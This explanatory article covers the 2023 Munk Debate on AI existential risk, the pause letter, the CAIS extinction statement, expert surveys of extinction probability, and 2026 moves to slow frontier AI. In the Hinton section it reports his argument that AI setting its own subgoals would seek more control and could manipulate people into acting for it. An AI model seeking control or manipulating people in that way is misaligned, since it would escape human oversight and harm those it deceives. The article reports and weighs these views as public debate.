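# The 2023 Munk Debate in context: how AI extinction risk became a public question in spring 2023

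## What was the Munk Debate, and what led up to it?

The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Four scientists debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat." The event, part of a Canadian debate series on public questions, sold out Roy Thomson Hall, a large concert hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023).

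Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the Montreal AI institute Mila, and Max Tegmark, a physicist and machine learning researcher at MIT, spoke for the resolution. Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction and analogy at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton. Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the listing for the event, mentions their shared award near the top. The three men had helped found deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and by June they disagreed in public about where it was heading. Hinton had left Google that spring to warn of AI's dangers.

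Rudyard Griffiths, who moderated the debate, defined an existential threat as either the end of human civilisation or a setback so bad that civilisation never regains its course. He gave this definition in interviews he recorded with the speakers just before the debate for The Hub (2023), a Canadian magazine. "Existential risk" means the same thing as "existential threat". The resolution didn't specify a probability or date, so people could vote yes whether they put the chance of disaster at 1% this century or expected it within ten years.

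Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement, followed by a short rebuttal. The speakers then held about 40 minutes of open discussion, and each gave a closing statement. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side whose share of the vote grew won, even if it was still in the minority.

### What the vote can and cannot tell us

Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the resolution and 33% against. 92% said they could change their minds, which Griffiths called a possible record for the series. Afterwards, a majority still supported the resolution, by 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the official results page, lists a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against the resolution.

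The second figure is much less reliable than the first. The voting system broke down, so the organisers asked people to vote by email, as Karl von Wendt described in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023). The recording of the debate ended with an early figure of 61%, which the organisers later revised to 64%. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied. Von Wendt, who openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, also counted raised hands among the people visible behind the stage and found almost a tie. That group was tiny and unrepresentative, but the count is the only evidence of opinion in the hall when the debate ended.

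The organisers had similar trouble in 2018, when they announced the wrong result from the stage at their first debate with live electronic voting and had to correct it afterwards (HuffPost, 2018).

How much could a 3-point swing prove even if the emails had come from a fair sample? Suppose 1,000 people voted each time, independently. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone tends to push it, is

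√(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. The drop is then about 1.4 standard errors. The usual 95% range runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 1, and two such samples from an audience that had not moved at all would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six.

More ballots would reduce that error but would not fix a worse problem, which is that the two sides may have replied at different rates. A small difference could produce the whole result even if nobody changed sides. For example, if 50% of the opponents answered the email and only 44% of the supporters did, the second count would come out at 64%.

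In a notice of 28 June, Munk Debates introduced an article about the result by saying that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions (Munk Debates, 2023). But the 3 percent was a net swing, which doesn't show how many people changed their minds. If 20% of the audience had gone from yes to no and 17% from no to yes, the net swing would also be 3 points, even though 37% had switched. Counting the people who switched requires matching each person's second vote with their first, as some debate series do. The Soho Forum's voting app excludes anyone who votes only once, as Epstein explains in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, although a partisan can still vote falsely the first time in order to "convert" later.

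A March 2026 study of nearly the same question matched people's answers from before and after a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people how likely they thought it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies went largely unhindered. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. About 180 people attended; 129 answered the first survey, 113 answered the second, and the researchers could match both answers for 89 people.

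The average estimate rose modestly, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged. The shift was largest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimates and none of whom lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

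Chance is unlikely to explain a split of 29 to 6, but other factors might. The speaker co-wrote the study, no opponent shared the stage, and people who have just heard a warning may feel some pressure to report alarm, even anonymously. The Harvard figures are therefore weak evidence of how a debate between evenly matched sides would affect an audience. They do show how much movement in opinion an average can hide, and the Toronto ballots provide no way to check for it.

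So the sturdier number from Toronto is the first one. Two thirds of the audience agreed with the resolution before anybody had spoken.

### Why two thirds arrived convinced

Nobody asked them for their reasons, and people who buy tickets for an evening on existential threats are hardly a random sample of Canadians. Still, the hall may not have been so unusual. In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 70% agreed, according to figures that Kestin and Soares quote. (To call something a priority is a weaker claim than to call it a threat, so the two percentages are only loosely comparable.)

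Mitchell had already argued the question against the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) announced. Three days before the Toronto debate, the Global News reporter Mannie (2023) observed that a year earlier most people had never heard of a large language model.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks a human can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in all areas. Fears about such systems mostly concern misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and rogue AI, Bengio's term for an autonomous AI system that could act in ways catastrophic for a large part of humanity. Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, and many researchers fear that failure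 could lead to rogue AI.

A large language model, or LLM, is a program that predicts text. Its developers collect an enormous number of documents and cut them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program takes a stretch of text and predicts the next token. Training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the correct token a little more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the predictions are very good. To write, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

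A model trained only through this process is poor at conversation. It may respond to a question with more questions, because questions in documents often appear in a series. Developers therefore add a second stage of training, which OpenAI (2022) described for ChatGPT in its launch post. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate model that scores answers, and adjusted the chatbot until its answers scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

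Very little of the technology behind ChatGPT was new when OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. The company had used the same methods for an earlier model, InstructGPT, and the underlying model, from its GPT-3.5 series, had finished training early that year. But more people could try ChatGPT, because it was free and ran in a browser. It also held a conversation, so a user could ask a follow-up question or complain about an answer. OpenAI warned from the first day that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense. LeCun told The Hub that the public's surprise was understandable, because the public sees a product arrive on a single day, whereas researchers had been surprised two or three years earlier.

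ChatGPT reached a million users within about five days, Fortune (2023) reported. By January 2023, two months after launch, it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, which would have made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. The estimate comes from the Swiss bank UBS, which used web traffic data from Similarweb, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). OpenAI's own records may differ. The same data showed about 13 million visitors a day in January, more than twice December's level. Whatever the exact total, tens of millions of people had talked to an LLM within one winter.

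### What GPT-4 added

OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5, on 14 March 2023. OpenAI said on its launch page that the difference could be subtle in casual conversation, but it showed on harder tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, the American qualifying test for lawyers, compared with 213 for GPT-3.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 school and professional subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4% correctly, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 75.2% for the best earlier system.

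The bar exam result made the headlines because OpenAI placed it around the top 10% of test-takers, but that ranking has not held up well. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced it to a comparison with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had already failed in July. The same score falls at about the 68th percentile among July candidates and about the 62nd among first-time test-takers. On the essays alone, GPT-4 scored below the average first-time test-taker. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the original researchers' grading of the essays. Those researchers reject the lower ranking, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. GPT-4 still did much better than GPT-3.5 after the correction, but the correction undermines the claim that it could outdo nine lawyers in ten, which is what most newspaper readers had met by June.

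The technical report also included some poor results, which got less attention. GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles from the website LeetCode. It scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for American school pupils, slightly worse than its predecessor. It still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

Another passage was arguably more important than the exams for judging what would come next. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final error at guessing the next token, using models that took at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power to train. It forecast part of the model's programming performance in a similar way, though other abilities remained hard to predict. Being able to roughly estimate the gains from more computing power gave the company a strong reason to buy more. OpenAI declined to publish the model's size or training details, partly because of competition.

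A week after GPT-4's release, researchers at Microsoft made a stronger claim about it than OpenAI had. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, described experiments with an early version of the model in mathematics, programming, law, medicine and other fields, and proposed that it could reasonably be seen as an early, still incomplete AGI. The researchers acknowledged that their approach was informal, and it relied heavily on worked examples. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest backer. Even so, AGI had been a term for something in the distant future, and a major company's research laboratory was now applying it, with qualifications, to a product that anyone could pay to use.

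GPT-4 looks modest by the standards of late 2026. It failed a school mathematics contest, while its successors prove theorems that had long been open and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### From ChatGPT to the debate

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **1 February 2023:** UBS publishes its estimate of 100 million monthly users.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
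- **22 March 2023:** Microsoft's researchers post the "Sparks" paper. The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's call for a halt to the training of more powerful systems, bears the same date.
- **1 May 2023:** Hinton's departure from Google becomes public.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the CAIS statement, a single sentence on the risk of extinction.
- **22 June 2023:** Bengio, Tegmark, LeCun and Mitchell meet in Toronto.

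## What did the pause letter ask for, and what came of it?

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter of about 600 words. Its main request was that all AI labs immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology. Tegmark, its president, co-founded it with Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier helped to found Skype.

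The Institute posed the risks as four questions: whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda, whether to automate every job, including the satisfying ones, whether to build nonhuman minds that could one day outnumber and replace humans, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Only the last two are existential threats in the sense used in the Toronto debate. Because the letter included all four, people with quite different worries could sign it.

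The Institute cited the GPT-4 technical report and Microsoft's "Sparks" paper as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. It also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important for outsiders to review a system before training began, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they added computing power. The Institute agreed and wrote that "that point is now."

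The Institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the labs didn't agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Companies could keep selling and improving their existing systems, and most AI research would continue. Meanwhile, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. The rules were to be strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators for AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, certification, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

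Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out at once that the letter gave no way to measure a model's "power" or to verify a pause. The organisers replied two days later, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that the total computation used in training was a good stand-in for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. But because OpenAI kept GPT-4's training details secret, nobody outside the company could say exactly where that threshold was.

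### Dates and signatures

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but Kahn's report appeared on 29 March, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* says Bengio signed that day. An embargo probably explains the gap. The Institute had privately approached hundreds of researchers and executives before publication, according to Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, and it later complained that someone had shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended. Someone had also added false names, and the Institute then tightened its checks.

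The letter had just over 1,100 signatures on 29 March and 27,565 on 5 May. In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute's page showed 31,810, so about 87% of the signatures arrived in the first five or six weeks. Struckman and Kupiec put the total above 50,000 in spring 2023, which doesn't fit the Institute's own figures. Besides Bengio, the best-known signatories were Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed, although their employer was one of the labs the Institute wanted to stop.

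### Why people signed a letter they expected to fail

Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first learned of it when the Institute asked them to sign.

In September 2023 Tegmark told Semafor's Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said many people were anxious about the speed of AI but kept quiet for fear of being called Luddites. His main aim was to make it respectable to ask whether development should slow down.

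An organiser whose request has failed has an obvious reason to say that success was never the goal. In March the Institute had said its "central hope" was that the competing companies would pause and use the time to coordinate. But it could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, and there is evidence from the time that many signatories expected very little.

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, contacted signatories of the pause letter for a course paper in April and May 2023. They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions in response, and spoke to 21 signatories in person. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one.

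A large majority didn't share the more apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter either. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the Institute had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but he expected the famous names to attract attention.

The respondents agreed that AI companies were moving too fast. They worried about convincing falsehoods, fraud, lost jobs and a few firms gaining too much power, and they wanted regulators and the public to notice. Some also hoped to help the developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave "some cover" to companies that wanted to be cautious. James Koppel, a software researcher, was unusual in worrying most about extinction. He argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to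 build more powerful systems.

About three quarters of the emails produced nothing, MIT is overrepresented, and people with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. The study therefore can't show how common each view was among the tens of thousands of signatories. It does support Tegmark's narrow point about expectations, and it shows the risk of treating each signature as agreement with everything in the letter, including what it said about extinction.

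### The case against a pause

Andrew Ng, a deep learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" as soon as it appeared. On 7 April he and LeCun argued against it in an online discussion that drew thousands of viewers, VentureBeat reported. Ng (2023), in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, then summarised their case. The fears behind the letter were unrealistic, a pause was unworkable unless governments intervened, which would be worse, and six months would do little good. (Other critics, such as the linguist Emily Bender, objected that talk of overly powerful AI drew attention away from harms already happening.)

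LeCun expected machines to match human intelligence within the next few decades, according to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, but he said that nobody yet had a blueprint for one. He compared trying to make such a machine safe to designing seatbelts before anyone had built a car. The Institute replied that no law of nature ruled out AGI, and that the consequences would be profound if it came sooner than expected. The Institute admitted that it might be wrong. Its argument assumes only that LeCun can't be sure AGI is far away.

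The two sides were closer on enforcement than they sounded. Ng thought competing labs and countries would never slow down by choice, and the Institute had asked for government action in case they didn't. But Ng thought it would be terrible policy for governments to halt a technology they didn't understand. The Institute disagreed, believing that the companies themselves would like a pause but feared their competitors, so a joint commitment would relieve the pressure on all of them.

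The Institute argued that six months was too short for rival countries to catch up. This is an awkward defence, because six months may also be too short for safety researchers to make much progress. The Institute conceded that its wider programme would take longer and said that the pause could help build the political will for it.

LeCun also wanted governments to regulate products but not research. Yet in the same conversation he described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development rather than research. By his own account, then, the letter was aimed largely at products, and his remaining disagreement with the Institute was about timing. The Institute wanted to intervene before a company trained a model, while LeCun would wait until the company had released it, perhaps in a small trial, and somebody had found real harm.

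The Institute's favourite precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Ng thought the comparison was poor because a germ can escape and no government can switch it off, whereas a government can order a company to shut down its servers. The difference is real, but it is less reassuring once a company has published a model for anyone to download and run.

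Ng's remark about timescales has aged worst. He supposed that AGI was fifty years away and asked what use a six-month pause would be with 49 and a half years still to go. Such a pause would take up 1% of fifty years but 10% of five. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading firms believed they could be close to automating AI research. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow it.

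Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the letter in a TIME magazine essay for asking far too little. Aaronson's *If AI scaling is to be shut down* summarises the essay as a call for a complete halt to AI scaling until researchers had solved alignment, with military strikes on data centres if necessary. Yudkowsky wrote that it was too late for "playing political chess about a six-month moratorium" for people who feared that their children would not live to grow up.

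Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was spending a year at OpenAI working on AI safety. He could imagine supporting a pause, perhaps after a single major tragedy caused by a generative model. But he asked the signatories whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press, and why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years. He also asked how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and how people who had just been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive could now call it a danger to humanity.

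Aaronson thought Yudkowsky's camp had straightforward answers. In their view, AI is unlike any earlier technology, six months is too little but better than nothing, scaling can resume when researchers can explain mathematically why their systems will do no harm, and GPT-4 is frightening because it is so impressive. He found this position consistent but was not persuaded. The signatories who dismissed both GPT's abilities and the predictions of catastrophe puzzled him more. One colleague explained that academics kept writing papers about the safety of one model only for OpenAI to replace it a few months later, and Aaronson joked that six months was just enough to get papers into conferences.

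His question about resuming exposed a weakness in the letter. The Institute's test was confidence that a system's effects would be positive and its risks manageable, but nobody could promise to pass it by September. The letter combined a fixed period, "at least six months", with a condition that had no end date. Some of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed thought GPT-4 was unimpressive but dangerous because it was unreliable and millions of people were using it. That worry was coherent, but a halt to training stronger models would not address faults in a product already on sale.

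### Did the letter bring about the meetings of May 2023?

No lab paused. When Albergotti told Tegmark in September 2023 that this was obvious, Tegmark didn't dispute it, but pointed to the public conversation and the Senate hearings that followed.

On 4 May, five weeks after the letter appeared, Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. On 16 May a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, testified beside him.

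But Tegmark gave no evidence of a causal link beyond the order of events, and he had organised the campaign. The popularity of ChatGPT and the release of GPT-4 had already given officials enough reason to summon the companies. In the week the letter was published, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, which the Institute listed as part of the growing momentum. The letter may not have prompted this request either. The Center's president had signed the letter, and both actions may have come from the same alarm about the same product.

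The letter's connection with UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, is more direct. According to the Institute, UNESCO used the letter to press its member states to move faster on ethical principles for AI. But the agency was promoting a policy it already had. The letter very likely made it easier for politicians to talk about stopping AI, which was Tegmark's stated aim, but there is little evidence that politicians in Washington would have stayed quiet without it.

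### Two sequels

The Institute tried again in October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which its own website dates to 22 September. The statement asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. By August 2026 the total was 134,015, more than four times the pause letter's.

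The 2025 statement dropped the six-month limit, which Aaronson had found arbitrary, and gave conditions for lifting the ban. It also removed the pressure on individual companies to stop specific training runs, because a lab could ignore the statement as long as it denied that its next model would be superintelligent. To object to the pause letter, a lab had to defend its next model.

Some companies slowed down briefly in 2026, on their own terms. Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed a two-week training pause in August after a hack involving the AI company Hugging Face. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable slowing at every leading lab. The Institute had asked for much the same thing in 2023.

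Later that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks had time to keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf asked why anyone should let the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the man whose company was winning the race.

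On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the internal numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. The company would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable.

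The delay is about a quarter as long as the pause the Institute asked for in 2023, and it binds only one company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought that figure slightly too low. The two assessments are compatible, because Amodei was measuring how much Anthropic gave up relative to its rivals and Lifland was measuring when the danger would arrive. The delay postpones the danger by less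 than six weeks because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run waits, and much of their progress will carry over to the model when training starts.

The 14-day wait should matter more if Anthropic maintains it while AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Lifland's group estimated that the wait would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The group would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the 2023 letter, had already compared Amodei's September proposal to driving near a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the details, he changed the slower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic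 is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Lifland's reasoning is also relevant to the original letter, because the Institute too proposed stopping the largest training runs while letting other research continue. AI did far less of the research in 2023, so the 2026 estimate doesn't apply directly, but a six-month halt to training would probably have delayed dangerous systems by less than six months.

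## How many AI experts thought extinction was a real risk?

Hinton did not sign the pause letter. He still worked for Google when it appeared, and in an interview published on 1 May 2023 he told The New York Times that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned. By the end of that month he had signed a warning about extinction, along with the heads of three leading AI companies.

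### Why Hinton changed his mind

Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had long thought computer models were less powerful than the human brain. Large language models changed his mind because they have far fewer connections than a brain, yet he estimated that they know a thousand times as much as any one person. They can also share what they learn.

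An LLM's knowledge is stored in its weights. A developer can run many identical copies on different machines, train each on different documents, and then combine the changes to their weights, so that every copy gains what any of them learned. A physicist has to pass on quantum mechanics by explaining it in words, which takes years. But Hinton's point applied to training, and in 2023, copies of ChatGPT talking to different users did not pass anything on to one another.

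His forecast changed too. In a March 2023 television interview, he said he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 years or less.

A machine can learn quickly without being dangerous, so Hinton also needed an argument about goals. He expected that someone would eventually let AI systems set their own subgoals, and he argued that "getting more control is a very good subgoal" because it helps with almost any other goal. A system much cleverer than people could also manipulate them into acting for it. This claim about control was a prediction about systems that nobody had built, whereas the claim about sharing rests on how the software works and is hard to dispute.

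Hinton had no solution. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect anyone to do so, given the competition between companies and between countries.

Geoffrey Hinton, who was 75, gave his age as one reason for leaving Google. He wrote on Twitter that he also wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on his employer. He denied that he had left to attack Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

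Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with much harsher criticism than Hinton's. Hinton had blamed competition for the danger and excused his employer, but Coxon held the companies responsible. Coxon had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic and wrote that neither was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quoted Coxon's post as saying, "No other human activity poses this level of danger."

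Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hinton has estimated the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. These figures are personal judgements and don't show how many other experts share them.

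### What the signatories of the CAIS statement agreed to

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the CAIS statement on 30 May 2023. The full text endorsed by its signatories is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says its organisers kept it short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They also wanted to create common knowledge, so that worried experts would know that others were worried too, and that the others knew it. A single sentence also left less to disagree with than the pause letter, which many people had signed while rejecting much of its content.

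More than 350 people initially signed the extinction statement, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also named Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The organisers checked each signature by email or personal contact. Of the four Toronto debaters, Bengio and Tegmark signed, and LeCun and Mitchell did not.

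A signatory accepts that AI could cause extinction and that reducing the risk should be a global priority. But the sentence, like the Toronto resolution, includes no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. It also includes no remedy, so Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it and keep training larger models, which the pause letter would have ruled out.

The Center's press release went further than the statement. Its headline placed the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", while the statement only listed the two as priorities "alongside" each other. Somebody could sign the statement while believing that nuclear war was far more likely.

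The signatures can't show what share of experts agreed, because nobody published a count of those who read the sentence and declined to sign. Many signatories also weren't AI researchers. The Center listed Altman under "Other Notable Figures", along with the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the law professor Laurence Tribe. To estimate the share, somebody has to choose researchers without knowing their opinions and then ask them.

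### Did half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

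The researchers asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, but 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it 0%.

AI Impacts asked a random subset of respondents a more direct question: "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." The median was again 5%. A different subset gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%.

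In April 2023 Tegmark wrote in TIME magazine that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Mitchell disputed this the same month in a Substack post subtitled "Fact-checking a widespread claim". Mathias Sundin, a Swedish commentator, criticized Tegmark by name in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* and recommended Mitchell's post.

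Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues later reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 162 people answered the question about control and 149 the more general one. These low numbers are a common objection to the results, but AI Impacts had deliberately given each question to a random subset of respondents, so each small group was a fair sample of them all. With 162 answers, the margin of error on a share of 50% is about 8 percentage points either way. The question about extremely bad outcomes had 559 answers, and its 48% has a margin of about 4 points.

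The 83% who didn't respond are a bigger problem. If exactly half of the 738 respondents put the risk at 10% or more, they make up about 9% of everyone contacted. The true share would then be 9% if no nonrespondents agreed and 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the answers alone can't narrow the range.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly discusses the 2023 survey, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gave some reasons to think the bias was small. The invitation didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the extinction questions. And people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. If worried researchers had been overrepresented, leaving out the people most interested in the subject should have lowered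 the median.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 survey because of how it framed its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (and no relation to the Munk debater), also did not respond. She suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. That may be true, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates.

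Tegmark's claim was therefore roughly right about the people who answered the survey. It overstated the evidence about "AI researchers", most of whom had not replied, and about "extinction", because respondents could also have had permanent disempowerment in mind. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the risk they imagined. Mitchell had good reason to object to the wording, but the evidence doesn't show that only a fringe of the field was worried.

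### Did the alarm of 2023 change researchers' minds?

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, four months after the Toronto debate, and invited people from six publication venues instead of two. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) responded. Grace and colleagues also added a question limited to the next 100 years.

| What respondents estimated | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
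|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median for the question about control is twice as high as the others, which exaggerates the difference in responses. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other if a few people change their answers. The shares behind the two medians, 47% and 51%, are only 4 points apart.

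On the question that nearly everyone answered, the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The drop is too large to attribute to chance. The wider pool of researchers might explain some of it, although Grace and colleagues found that people from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest. The median estimate had also been 5% in 2016, so the alarm of spring 2023 did not follow a surge of worry among researchers in general. Most of the public had never heard that estimate.

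The experts also disagreed widely, which a median doesn't show. Kauk (2026) calculated in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers from the 1,321 people who answered the general question ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 LLMs, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Those answers probably reflected published polls and other human writing, so people who ask a chatbot may wrongly conclude that the experts agreed.

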